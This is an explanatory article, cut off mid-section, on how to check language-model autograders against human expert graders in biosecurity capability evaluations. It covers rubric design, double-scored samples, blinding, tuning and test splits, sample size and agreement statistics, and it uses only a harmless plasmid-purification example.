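# Checking AI graders against human experts in biosecurity evaluations

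## Why models are replacing experts as graders

Companies that build large language models, and the government institutes that test them, try to find out before release whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Part of the testing uses biology exam questions. A short script can mark the multiple-choice questions, but others call for a page or more of writing, which someone who knows laboratory work has to read and judge. Few people can do this well for dangerous pathogens, and since 2024 developers have increasingly given the job to another language model, known as an autograder. The usual way to check whether its scores can replace an expert's is to have both grade the same answers and compare the results.

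### What the questions ask

A long-form biorisk question is an open-ended question about a step towards a biological threat. The model under test answers it in paragraphs or as a laboratory protocol. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe the version that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) developed. They expect a good answer to exceed 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with about 300 for an ordinary benchmark answer. A human expert would need several hours to write a perfect long-form answer.

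Somebody at a laboratory bench needs a whole plan with the steps in the right order. A multiple-choice question can't test whether a model can write one, because it supplies the candidate answers and tests a single decision. OpenAI's results on ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, give a rough idea of how much the format matters. In September 2024, OpenAI's *o1 system card* reported that a near-final version of o1-preview scored 73 percent on the multiple-choice form. For the December card, OpenAI (2024) removed the options and asked for short written answers. Every model then scored below 42 percent, the median for 19 PhD scientists. If each question had four options, lucky guesses would explain about nine of the thirty-odd points lost. Most of the rest were presumably lost because producing a right answer is harder than recognizing one.

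Easy questions also become less useful over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult tasks. This gives testers a reason to use harder questions. One way to make questions harder is to ask for open answers, but these have no answer key.

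### One answer, from question to score

A harmless example is a question that asks for a protocol to purify a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from ordinary laboratory bacteria. A specialist first writes a rubric, a scoring guide that lists the requirements for an answer, called rubric items, and the points each one earns. The model under test then writes a fluent protocol that is correct except that it says to wash the purification column with water. DNA sticks to the silica in the column when the solution is very salty and comes off in water, so this wash rinses the plasmid into the waste.

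| Rubric item (invented example) | Points | Expert | Autograder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin down the bacteria, discard the medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Break the cells open with alkaline detergent, mixing gently | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neutralize, spin, keep the clear liquid | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bind the plasmid to the column, wash with an ethanol buffer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Release the plasmid in a little water or weak buffer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
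| Measure the amount and purity of the DNA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The expert grader checks the protocol against the rubric, knows how water affects the column, and gives no points for the wash. The resulting total of 8 is the expert reference score. The autograder gets a prompt containing the question, the rubric and the answer, and returns points, usually with a short justification. Here it matches the wash step in the answer to the one in the rubric and awards full marks.

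Even the expert's score of 8 is too high for a protocol that leaves its reader with an empty tube. Pencharz and colleagues avoid this problem by using levels from 0 to 10, each of which includes every requirement of the levels below. The grader moves up the levels until the procedure fails a requirement, then stops. A score under 5 means the procedure lacks something essential. If the plasmid rubric worked that way, the expert would stop after the third item and give 5, while the autograder, having missed the mistake, would still give 10. Their scores would then differ by five points instead of two.

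### From experts to models

The starting point is *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), a study OpenAI ran with the biosecurity specialists Gryphon Scientific. Fifty biologists with PhDs and fifty students each attempted five tasks, producing nearly 500 written answers. Half of the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Gryphon wrote a rubric for each task, and one of its experts, who had a PhD in virology and more than a decade in threat assessment, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second expert confirmed the scores. OpenAI then ran its autograder on the answers as a third check.

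The human graders did not know which answers were written with GPT-4's help. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and neither difference was statistically significant. Blinding mattered because a grader who favored answers written with or without GPT-4 by one point would have changed the finding.

Within eight months the order had reversed. When OpenAI tested o1-preview in September 2024, a version of o1-preview graded the long-form answers and an expert checked the grader. The US and UK government institutes used a similar method when they tested o1. According to NIST, the US standards agency, another model graded most answers in their question-and-answer tests, and a human who knew the correct answers then checked them. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), at the research organization RAND, built an autograder for laboratory protocols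 because, they wrote, expert evaluation is often "costly and time-intensive". In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, they used it on 11 models and found early signs of parity with experts.

Many chemical and biological evaluations still rely on human graders, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations. The standard asks developers to state those graders' qualifications.

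### Testing the reasons

Cost is the reason given most often, and RAND has the best figures on it. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), three research assistants graded 48 answers to specialist biology questions. Each assistant took about four hours at $60 an hour, so one pass cost $240. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the same answers for about 16 cents in 16 seconds, which is 1,500 times cheaper and 900 times faster. From this and a similar trial on school essays, RAND estimated that using the model saves more than a thousandfold in both time and money. At crowd-work pay, about $16 an hour with fees, the model would still be over 400 times cheaper.

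All of these comparisons are with nonexperts. The assistants had taken no more than introductory college biology, so no developer would ask them whether a virology protocol works. The estimate also assumes that experts have already graded the answers, because their grades are needed to check either kind of grader. Published figures for expert grading are hard to find.

If a specialist charges $200 an hour and keeps the assistants' pace of five minutes an answer, grading the 48 answers costs $800. That is around 5,000 times the price of the model, but still little for a company that trains frontier models. Cost matters more when there are more answers. In the o1-preview system card, OpenAI reported averages of 200 trials at each of five stages for three models. If each trial was one answer, a single grader would need 250 hours to grade all 3,000, at a cost of $50,000. A large developer could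 afford that too. For the same system card, OpenAI collected 5,575 comparisons from 44 biology experts, who judged models' answers against human ones. When OpenAI called human studies expensive in January 2024, it meant the cost of participants, software and security, not graders. So cost is probably a weaker reason for the biggest companies to replace experts than it seems, and a better one for the small groups that test models from outside.

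The strongest argument for autograders is speed. The biosecurity group SecureBio had pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. One of its tests, World Class Bio, consists of 96 open questions with rubrics, and SecureBio ran it at least ten times. Grading 960 answers at five minutes each would take one person 80 hours, or two working weeks, for one test of one version. Answers that are protocols several pages long would take far more than five minutes each. SecureBio still used three experts with PhDs that week for work a rubric cannot capture, about 22 hours of open-ended conversation with the models.

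Developers also have to grade repeatedly, because a model keeps changing until its release and each version produces a new set of answers. On ProtocolQA, the near-final o1-preview scored 73 percent and the final version scored 81 percent. Testers also need a version without refusal training, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only" or "pre-mitigation", because refusals lower scores. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the released models scored about zero on Gryphon's long-form questions because they always refused.

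However, averaging over repeated runs reduces only random error. Suppose a model's score on a question varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of 200 runs then has a standard error of 2/√200, or about 0.14 points. If the grader gives one point too many every time, the average is still one point too high, and the small standard error makes it look more accurate than it is.

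The evidence that model graders are consistent is mixed. Pencharz and colleagues run their autograder ten times on each answer and report the median, which would be unnecessary if it always gave the same score. Dev and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and found so little variation that they ran each method once. They left out reasoning models partly because many of these do not allow that setting. Developers can, however, keep using the same grader as new models are released. OpenAI still used o1-preview when it graded o1 in December 2024, so old and new models were graded by the same model. But a consistent grader can repeat the same mistake, and the one in the plasmid example might well approve the water wash every time.

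The last reason is to expose fewer people to hazardous information. OpenAI limited the number of participants in its 2024 study partly because it worried that every run would create a new group of people who knew more about making biological threats. This worry applies much less to graders, since the two who scored that study were specialists who already knew the field.

### What experts still have to do

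An autograder needs a rubric, and writing one takes expert time. Pencharz and colleagues went through several rounds of revision before their autograder's scores tracked human experts' scores, and little of that effort carried over to the next task. The rubric has to list every workable approach, because the autograder will mark down valid methods that it omits. For OpenAI's benchmark *LifeSciBench*, a domain specialist wrote each task and rubric, and other reviewers then checked them in several rounds.

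Experts must also score a sample of answers by hand to check whether the autograder agrees with them. For each task, the UK institute picks five answers that its autograder rated feasible and gives them to two experts. Three biologists with doctorates supplied the reference scores for RAND's 48 biology answers.

Grading with a model still means sending hazardous text to a machine, often one run by another company. Dev and colleagues did not publish their biology rubrics because the content was sensitive, but they graded mainly through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and sent some calls directly to OpenAI and Anthropic. A grading prompt contains the question, the scoring guide and the answer, which together are more useful to a thief than any one alone. A developer can keep this material in-house by grading with its own model on its own machines. To do the same, an outside tester would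 have to run an open-weight model itself.

Reliance on human experts has also drawn criticism. In September 2026, outside experts reviewed what Anthropic had published about the biological and chemical risks of its model Claude Mythos 5.1. They agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design a novel weapon, but they objected that the evidence relied on time-consuming, subjective evaluations by possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They asked Anthropic to enlist more experts and also called for new automated tests, since slow human judgment may not keep up with faster releases.

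The reviewers had access only to public documents, and much of the work they criticized was open-ended probing, which is harder to grade automatically than a written exam. An autograder also would not solve the problem if the same three people wrote its rubric and supplied the scores for checking it. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own method, whose threshold for a feasible answer depends on the views of a few specialists.

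### What depends on the scores

In 2024 OpenAI used its biology results as indicators of risk. When a score reached or approached a threshold, a Safety Advisory Group studied the evidence and rated the model low, medium, high or critical. The company's rules barred further development of any model still rated critical after safety training. A lenient autograder can therefore raise a false alarm, and a harsh one can let a dangerous model through. OpenAI thought the second mistake could be much worse.

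Comparisons between models and human experts also depend on the grader. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives an approximate expert baseline of 20 percent on the long-form questions. The comparison still holds if an autograder inflates everyone's scores equally, but if it favors the long, tidy answers that models tend to write, a model can outscore the experts without knowing more than they do.

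Forecasters also use such results. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but it rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Another condition was strong performance on long-form biorisk questions, which the institute thought models had probably already achieved.

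## Collecting the expert scores to test against

The double-scored sample is the set of answers graded by both the experts and the autograder, and its design determines what can be concluded from their agreement. The autograder may match the experts because it grades well, but also because the answers were easy to grade, or because the developer kept adjusting the rubric until the scores on those answers matched. Exam boards faced these problems with essays long before language models, and ETS, the American organization that runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, describes much of the standard method in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021).

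### Choosing questions and answers

The sample needs questions from every part of the evaluation, because a grader that does well on one question can do badly on another. In a case study that ETS describes, people and a computer scored answers to five short questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.86 on one question and 0.50 on another. A developer whose evaluation covers five stages of a process can draw questions at random within each stage, so that no stage ends up with very few questions by chance.

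The answers should range from very bad to very good. If the experts fail 43 of 48 answers, an autograder that fails everything would match them about 90 percent of the time without being able to judge biology. Taking answers from several models of different strengths usually gives a wider spread. ETS also allows extra answers from rare score levels, as long as the analysis corrects for their extra weight.

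That correction matters because answers picked for being unusual are often harder to grade. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, two people checked a model's grades on a random sample of requests and on a smaller group chosen for special attention. Where they reached a definite verdict, they agreed with the model on 92 of 99 requests in the random sample (93 percent) but only 14 of 21 in the chosen group (67 percent). Pooling the two would give 88 percent, which is too low for the random sample and much too high for the chosen group.

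Choosing answers by the autograder's own scores also hides some of its mistakes. The UK institute gives its experts five answers per task that its autograder rated feasible. This can expose an autograder that is too lenient, but the experts never see good answers that it wrongly failed. Failing a good answer may be the worse mistake in a test for dangerous abilities, so the experts should see some of the failed answers too.

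Some answers should come from models as strong as any the autograder will later grade. A weak model tends to make obvious mistakes, while a strong one may write a competent protocol with a single wrong step, like the water wash in the plasmid example. All 48 answers in BioTAQ, the biology set that Dev and colleagues used, came from Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Agreement on those answers is poor evidence that an autograder can grade a frontier model. By April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had beaten every human expert's score on SecureBio's fixed-question tests. A double-scored sample goes out of date as models improve, so developers have to keep adding answers. If the evaluation compares models with people, the sample also needs answers written by people.

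### Scoring the answers

The experts shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, or whether a person did. Removing the names is easy, but a model's long, tidy style is harder to hide. A tester can put every answer into the same plain format. The autograder then has to grade the reformatted versions too, so that it and the experts are grading the same text.

ETS recommends assigning answers to graders at random and telling graders as little as possible about the writers. One reason is the halo effect, in which a grader's opinion of one answer influences the scores for the same writer's other answers. Shuffling together answers from different models and to different questions reduces this effect. Graders' standards also drift over time, which ETS detects by mixing previously scored answers in with new ones and checking whether they still get the same scores.

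The autograder's score also has to be hidden from the experts. In *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), a study of templates for medical consultations, three clinicians reviewed an autograder's decisions about which items in a model's template matched those in an expert's, and 94 percent of their ratings fully agreed with the autograder's matches. This is good evidence that the matches were acceptable, but weaker evidence that the clinicians would have made the same ones unaided, since people often accept a plausible decision they would not have reached themselves.

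At least two experts should score each answer without conferring. *LabCompiler* (2026), which describes a system for turning imperfect laboratory protocols into executable steps, came close to this design. Eight people with three to five years of biological research or laboratory experience checked 30 percent of the model-graded answers, and each checked answer received two independent ratings. RAND's TwistDNA set, which records AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, has a broader range of models than BioTAQ but fewer graders. It contains 70 logs from seven models, and only one of three biologists scored each log, so nobody can tell from the scores how often a second biologist would have disagreed.

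The developer then has to combine the scores into one expert reference score. Averaging works when the gaps are small, but it works badly when one expert has spotted a fatal mistake that the other missed. On a scale that stops at the first failed requirement, scores of 2 and 9 average to 5.5, which reflects neither expert's judgment. The experts should discuss such cases, still without seeing the autograder's score, or a third expert should read the answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent and that leaving the decision to one person gives that person too much influence.

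Whatever rule the developer uses to settle disagreements, it should keep the original scores, because they record how far the experts disagreed before they talked. It should also keep the disputed answers in the sample. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives illustrative wording in which graders discuss their differences and exclude any question they can't settle. Excluding the hardest cases makes the set easier to grade, so the autograder will probably look better than it is.

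### What disagreement between experts means

Suppose two experts and an autograder each score four plasmid protocols from 0 to 10.

| Answer (invented scores) | Expert A | Expert B | Autograder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The autograder differs from both expert A and expert B by one point on average. A developer who had hired only expert A couldn't tell whether the autograder or the expert was at fault. But the two experts also differ from each other by one point on average, so the autograder's gap doesn't show that it is worse than a person. The gap falls to 0.75 when the autograder is compared with the average of the two experts' scores, because some of their individual quirks cancel out in the average.

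Expert disagreement also puts a ceiling on the agreement that any autograder can reach. ETS uses a standard formula for this:

correlation with one expert = correlation with the true score × √reliability

An answer's true score is the average it would get from an unlimited number of trained graders. Reliability here is the correlation between the scores of two experts who grade independently. If reliability is 0.6, an autograder that always gave the true score would correlate with one expert's scores at only √0.6, or about 0.77. Averaging the scores of three such experts raises reliability to (3 × 0.6)/(1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 0.82, and the same autograder would correlate with that average at about 0.90.

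In this example, the perfect autograder agrees with an expert better than the experts agree with each other (0.77 versus 0.6). So an autograder that agrees with experts only as well as they agree with each other, like the one in the table, may be about as error-prone as a single expert. That could still be good enough to replace one, but a better result is possible.

An AI grader's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. On two questions in the ETS case study, the computer had similar agreement with human graders, at 0.50 and 0.56. Two people agreed with each other at 0.85 on the first question and 0.53 on the second, so the computer was far worse than a person on the first and about as good on the second.

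Matching the experts proves little when they agree poorly with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and models answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. The experts' agreement on the multiple-choice questions was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study added each model to the group of experts and checked whether agreement fell, but one more discordant member may make little difference in a group that already disagrees so much. A similar doubt applies to *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), where the autograder agreed with human graders on business questions nearly as well as they agreed with each other, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with theirs. The paper reasonably concludes only that the scores are good enough to track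 relative progress.

Matching a panel is stronger evidence than matching one expert, because a panel's scores show how much experts normally disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a procedure for comparing a model with a panel. It sets aside each human grader in turn and checks, for each answer, whether the model or that grader came closer to the others. The model passes if it does at least as well as half of the graders, after a statistical test and an allowance for its lower cost. The procedure needs at least three graders, because with two, setting one aside would leave a single expert's opinion as the standard.

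The procedure requires the same people to grade the whole sample, which is awkward if some questions need a virologist and others an expert in fermentation. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their test draws three human scores for each answer, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than a set margin, normally 10 percent. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, none of which the paper presents as a biosecurity test. The models passed in 35 percent of cases with a standard prompt and in 47 percent with the best prompt for each. The result depended mainly on the task, so passing in one field is not a good reason to skip the test in another.

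Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, which is a low bar for decisions about dangerous capabilities. No test of this kind can detect a mistake that all the experts share. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) wrote in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that we are nearing a point where "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance". This is an opinion, because their study measured how much models help novices and not how well experts grade. Checking a protocol against a rubric is also easier than writing the protocol. But if models keep outscoring experts, the experts will need more time and reference material, and for some steps only a laboratory trial will show who is right.

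### Keeping some answers for the test

Developers rarely get a rubric right the first time, so they compare the autograder's scores with an expert's, find out why they differ, and revise the rubric or the prompt. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the autograder of Persaud and colleagues as one whose overly rigid grading criteria needed this kind of correction. The process improves the rubric, but the resulting agreement with the expert is not a fair measure of the autograder, because the developer has fitted the rubric to those answers.

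Suppose an autograder matches one expert on 14 of 20 answers, or 70 percent. The developer studies the six mismatches and adds a line to the rubric for each, such as one that accepts an alternative buffer or one that takes off a point for a missing temperature. After three rounds of revision, the autograder matches the expert on 19 of the 20, or 95 percent. Some of the new lines correct real gaps in the rubric, but others apply only to one answer's wording or reflect the expert's personal habits. On 20 fresh answers, the autograder matches the expert on 16, or 80 percent. It has improved, but without the fresh answers the developer would have reported 95 percent.

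A developer who tries several versions of a grading prompt, picks the one that best matches the expert, and reports its score on the same answers will usually overstate its agreement with the expert. For example, if ten versions would each match the expert on 80 percent of answers in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best of the ten would match on about 93 percent of a given set of 20 answers, on average. The real effect is smaller because similar prompts tend to make the same mistakes.

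The developer should divide the double-scored sample into tuning answers and test answers before adjusting the autograder. The developer uses the tuning answers to improve the rubric and the prompt, then runs the finished autograder once on the test answers. ETS also uses part of the tuning sample to choose between competing versions, so that the final test isn't used for that choice. If the developer changes the rubric again after a bad test result, those test answers become tuning answers, and the next test needs new ones.

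How to divide the sample depends on what the developer wants to claim. A rubric written for a single question can only be tested on other answers to that question. A general grading prompt should also be tested on questions that played no part in its design. If near-identical answers from one model appear on both sides of the split, the test is easier than it looks, so it helps to reserve all the answers from at least one strong model for testing. At least one of the experts who score the test answers should be someone whose feedback did not shape the rubric. Otherwise the autograder may do well on the test because it has learned one person's preferences.

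Persaud and colleagues themselves called for a more rigorous study of their autograder's accuracy.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose an autograder gives the same pass or fail verdict as the experts on 43 of 48 test answers. That is 90 percent agreement, but another 48 answers would probably give a somewhat different figure. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson 95 percent interval. For *n* answers and a proportion *p* that match, its limits are:

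(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 43 matches out of 48, the interval runs from 77.8 to 95.5 percent, so the autograder might disagree with the experts on as few as one answer in 22 or on more than one in five. The simpler textbook formula gives 81 to 98 percent, which is too favorable to the autograder. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Skewed Score*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, that intervals of this simpler type often understate the uncertainty in small samples.

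With 200 answers and the same rate of agreement (179 matches), the interval narrows to 84.5–93.0 percent. Using about four times as many answers makes the interval roughly half as wide.

Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 examples for their test, and Omar and colleagues found that about 100 are often enough for theirs. Both figures are for a single verdict on the whole task. If 100 answers are spread evenly over five parts of an evaluation, each part has 20, and 18 matches out of 20 give a confidence interval of 70 to 97 percent for the agreement rate, which is too wide to show that the autograder works on that part. Expert time limits how many answers a developer can have scored. If three experts each spend half an hour on each of 100 protocols, the scoring takes 150 hours and costs $30,000 at $200 an hour.

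The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but several answers to the same question are not. If ten answers lose points for using a valid method that the rubric omits, they reveal only one fault. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how similar the results are for answers to the same question. If the 200 answers consist of ten for each of 20 questions and ρ is 0.3, they count as 200/3.7, or about 54, independent answers. The interval widens again to between 79 and 95 percent, close to the interval for 48 independent answers.

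Treating ratings as independent can greatly understate the margin of error when graders score many rubric items per answer. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports 6,075 pairs of expert and model ratings, with 80 percent exact agreement. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But they come from 108 answers about 12 cases, so the real margin is probably much wider.

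Adding questions is therefore usually better than collecting more answers to existing ones. Dubois and colleagues also propose statistical models that separately estimate how lenient each grader is, how hard each question is, and whether some graders treat particular questions differently. These models can use data in which each expert has scored only some of the answers.

### Handling hazardous material

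A double-scored sample can be more sensitive than the evaluation it comes from, because it often includes experts' notes on why a protocol would fail, and those notes could help someone fix the protocol. Developers should limit who can see the sample and store the experts' comments separately from the scores, since the comparison needs only the scores.

Some of SecureBio's precautions for its evaluations would also suit these samples. It keeps one set of tasks entirely in-house, and it marks its evaluations with canary strings (unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find). For the other tasks in its private evaluations, it withholds the solutions and scoring information from AI companies and reports only summary results, so that companies can't tune a model to particular questions.

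If the questions are harmless stand-ins, a developer can recruit from a much larger pool of biologists, and others can repeat the test if the developer publishes the answers and scores. Persaud and colleagues, for example, asked for protocols for common laboratory techniques that could be used to make proxies for biological threats.

However, many manuals describe routine procedures, so an autograder may grade answers about them far more accurately than answers about work with a rare pathogen. Harmless stand-in questions also can't show whether the autograder will refuse to grade a hazardous answer, or mark it down for being dangerous when the rubric covers only correctness. A developer can do most of the tuning on harmless questions, but the final test has to include some real ones, scored by experts with permission to see them.

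## Measuring agreement between autograder and experts

Once the experts and the autograder have scored the same answers, the developer has to summarize how closely the two sets of scores match. For the same scores, one statistic can indicate close agreement while another indicates poor agreement. In this invented example, ten answers each have an expert reference score and an autograder score, both from 0 to 10.

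| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Autograder | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Difference | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

The autograder ranks the answers in nearly the same order as the experts do, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98. But it gives every answer one or two points more than the experts do. With a pass mark of 7, the experts pass three of the ten answers and the autograder passes six. If a developer reported only the correlation, readers would not see that the autograder's scores are too high.

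### The size and direction of the errors

If *a* is the autograder's score for an answer, *e* is the experts' score and *n* is the number of answers, then:

signed bias = Σ(*a* − *e*)/*n*

mean absolute error = Σ|*a* − *e*|/*n*

normalized mean absolute error = mean absolute error/length of the scale

The differences in the table add up to 16, so the signed bias is +1.6 and the mean absolute error is also 1.6. Dividing by 10 gives a normalized error of 0.16. Bias and absolute error are equal here only because every error is in the same direction. When errors go in both directions, they partly cancel in the bias, so an autograder can have almost no bias while being wrong about most answers. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's grades for 45 German law exam solutions with those of legal experts. On a 100-point scale, the model's average was within 0.01 points of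 the experts' average, but its score for a typical solution differed from the experts' by 10.8 points.

Dev and colleagues used normalized mean absolute error as their main measure, which let them compare results from different scales, such as 1 to 6 for school essays and 0 to 6 for logs of DNA orders. The normalization is only rough, though. In the law study, the error of 10.8 points was 0.11 of the 100-point scale. After conversion to German law grades, which run from 0 to 18, the error was 2.7 points, or 0.15 of the scale. The model and the solutions were the same, but the conversion between the scales is not linear.

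A normalized error of 0.16 is also only slightly better than that of a grader that gave all ten answers 5 points without reading them. That grader's error would be 0.18, because most of the experts' scores are near the middle of the scale. Developers should report this kind of baseline next to the autograder's error.

An average can also hide a single very bad mistake. Suppose an autograder matches the experts on nine of ten answers but gives 10 points to the last, a protocol worth 2. Its normalized error is 0.08, half that of the autograder in the table, yet it has approved a useless protocol. The root mean squared error, √(Σ(*a* − *e*)²/*n*), gives such mistakes more weight. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for testing question-answering systems, points out that a value well above the mean absolute error suggests that a few errors are much larger than the rest. In this example, the root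 mean squared error is 2.5 points and the mean absolute error is 0.8. For the autograder in the table, they are 1.7 and 1.6, so its errors are all of similar size.

### Whether the scores rise and fall together

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*e* − *ē*)/√(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*e* − *ē*)²)

Here *ā* and *ē* are the average scores, 7.0 and 5.4. In the example, *r* is 39/√(36 × 44.4), or 0.98. Subtracting each grader's average removes the bias. If the autograder added another three points to every answer, or halved all its scores, the correlation would still be 0.98.

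Correlation also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Removing the two best and two worst answers lowers it to 0.93, although the remaining errors are about as large as before. This is another reason to be careful with figures from samples that mix very weak and very strong models.

Spearman's rank correlation, also 0.98 here, applies the same formula to the rank each grader gives each answer. It suits an autograder that gets the order right but spaces the scores unevenly. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality in medical AI, warns that Spearman's correlation is sensitive to ties and unstable in small samples. Ties are common when a rubric has only a few possible totals.

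*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first screen, which the lenient autograder in the example would easily pass. Models that pass must then have chance-corrected agreement with people within one standard deviation of the human graders' average.

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, can include the bias, but only in some versions. In general terms, it is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. For two graders, the two main versions are:

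consistency = (*R* − *E*)/(*R* + *E*)

absolute agreement = (*R* − *E*)/(*R* + *E* + 2(*C* − *E*)/*n*)

*R*, *C* and *E* are mean squares from an analysis of variance. *R* measures the variation between answers, *C* the variation between the graders' averages, and *E* the remaining variation. In the example they are 8.8, 12.8 and 0.13. Consistency is 0.97, but absolute agreement is 0.76 because it includes *C*, which reflects the autograder's leniency. If a paper reports an ICC without naming the version, readers can't tell whether the figure accounts for differences in leniency.

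Another version of the ICC estimates the reliability of a panel's average score. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking language models, uses (*R* − *E*)/*R*, which has no term for leniency and would be 0.98 here. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), this kind of ICC was 0.888 for the human reviewers, but their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was only 0.43 to 0.47. The paper attributes the gap to reviewers who consistently scored higher or lower than others. Part of the gap must also arise because the ICC describes the panel's average, which is more reliable than any one reviewer, while alpha describes individual reviewers.

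### Whether the verdicts match

Percent agreement is the number of matching scores divided by the number of answers. In the example, it is 0 percent if scores must be identical to match, 40 percent if they can differ by one point, and 70 percent if only the pass or fail result must match. A developer has to state which definition applies. Some of the matches may be due to chance under any of them.

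Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement is *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if two graders each passed answers at random at their usual rates. The experts pass 30 percent and the autograder 60 percent, so *p*ₑ is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.46)/0.54, or 0.44. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) introduces the term "kappa deflation" for the gap between raw agreement and kappa, which here is 0.26. Kappa is zero for the autograder in the previous section that failed every answer and still matched the experts on 90 percent of them.

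Results reported in different measures are hard to compare. An agreement rate of 80 percent in one study may reflect better or worse agreement than a kappa of 0.6 in another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model graders in medicine, could chart agreement rates for 13 studies and kappa for ten.

Ordinary kappa suits verdicts but not long scales, because a 9 against a 10 counts as much as a 0 against a 10. On the exact scores in the example, it is −0.12, slightly worse than chance. Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by its size:

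weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty for the actual pairs of scores)/(average penalty if the scores were paired at random)

With linear weights, the penalty is the gap between the scores, and weighted kappa is 1 − 1.6/2.64, or 0.39. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the gap, and kappa is 1 − 2.8/10.6, or 0.74. So a developer could nearly double the reported figure by changing the weights. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on models that extract legal reasoning, usefully reports both. For ratings of how general a legal issue was, the two kappas were 0.40 and 0.48, while the Pearson correlation was 0.63.

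No single kappa threshold suits every task, because the experts' own disagreement limits how high an autograder's kappa can be. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) handles this well by comparing each model grader's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of its five human annotators.

Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when almost all the verdicts are the same. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and kappa can fall sharply on such sets even when raw agreement is high. It prefers alternatives such as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers chatbots' replies to users with psychosis, uses kappa because most verdicts were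 expected to be negative.

Suppose experts find a fatal fault in three of 100 protocols. The autograder also flags three, but only one of them is among the experts' three. Raw agreement is 96 percent and AC1 is 0.96, while kappa is 0.31. Kappa better reflects how poor this autograder is, since it misses two of the three fatal faults. But kappa depends on very few protocols here, and would have been 0.66 if the autograder had found one more fault and raised one fewer false alarm. For rare faults, the counts themselves are more informative.

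### Errors on single rubric items

Precision and recall turn those counts into rates. If the aim is to detect faults, then:

precision = faults correctly flagged/all answers flagged

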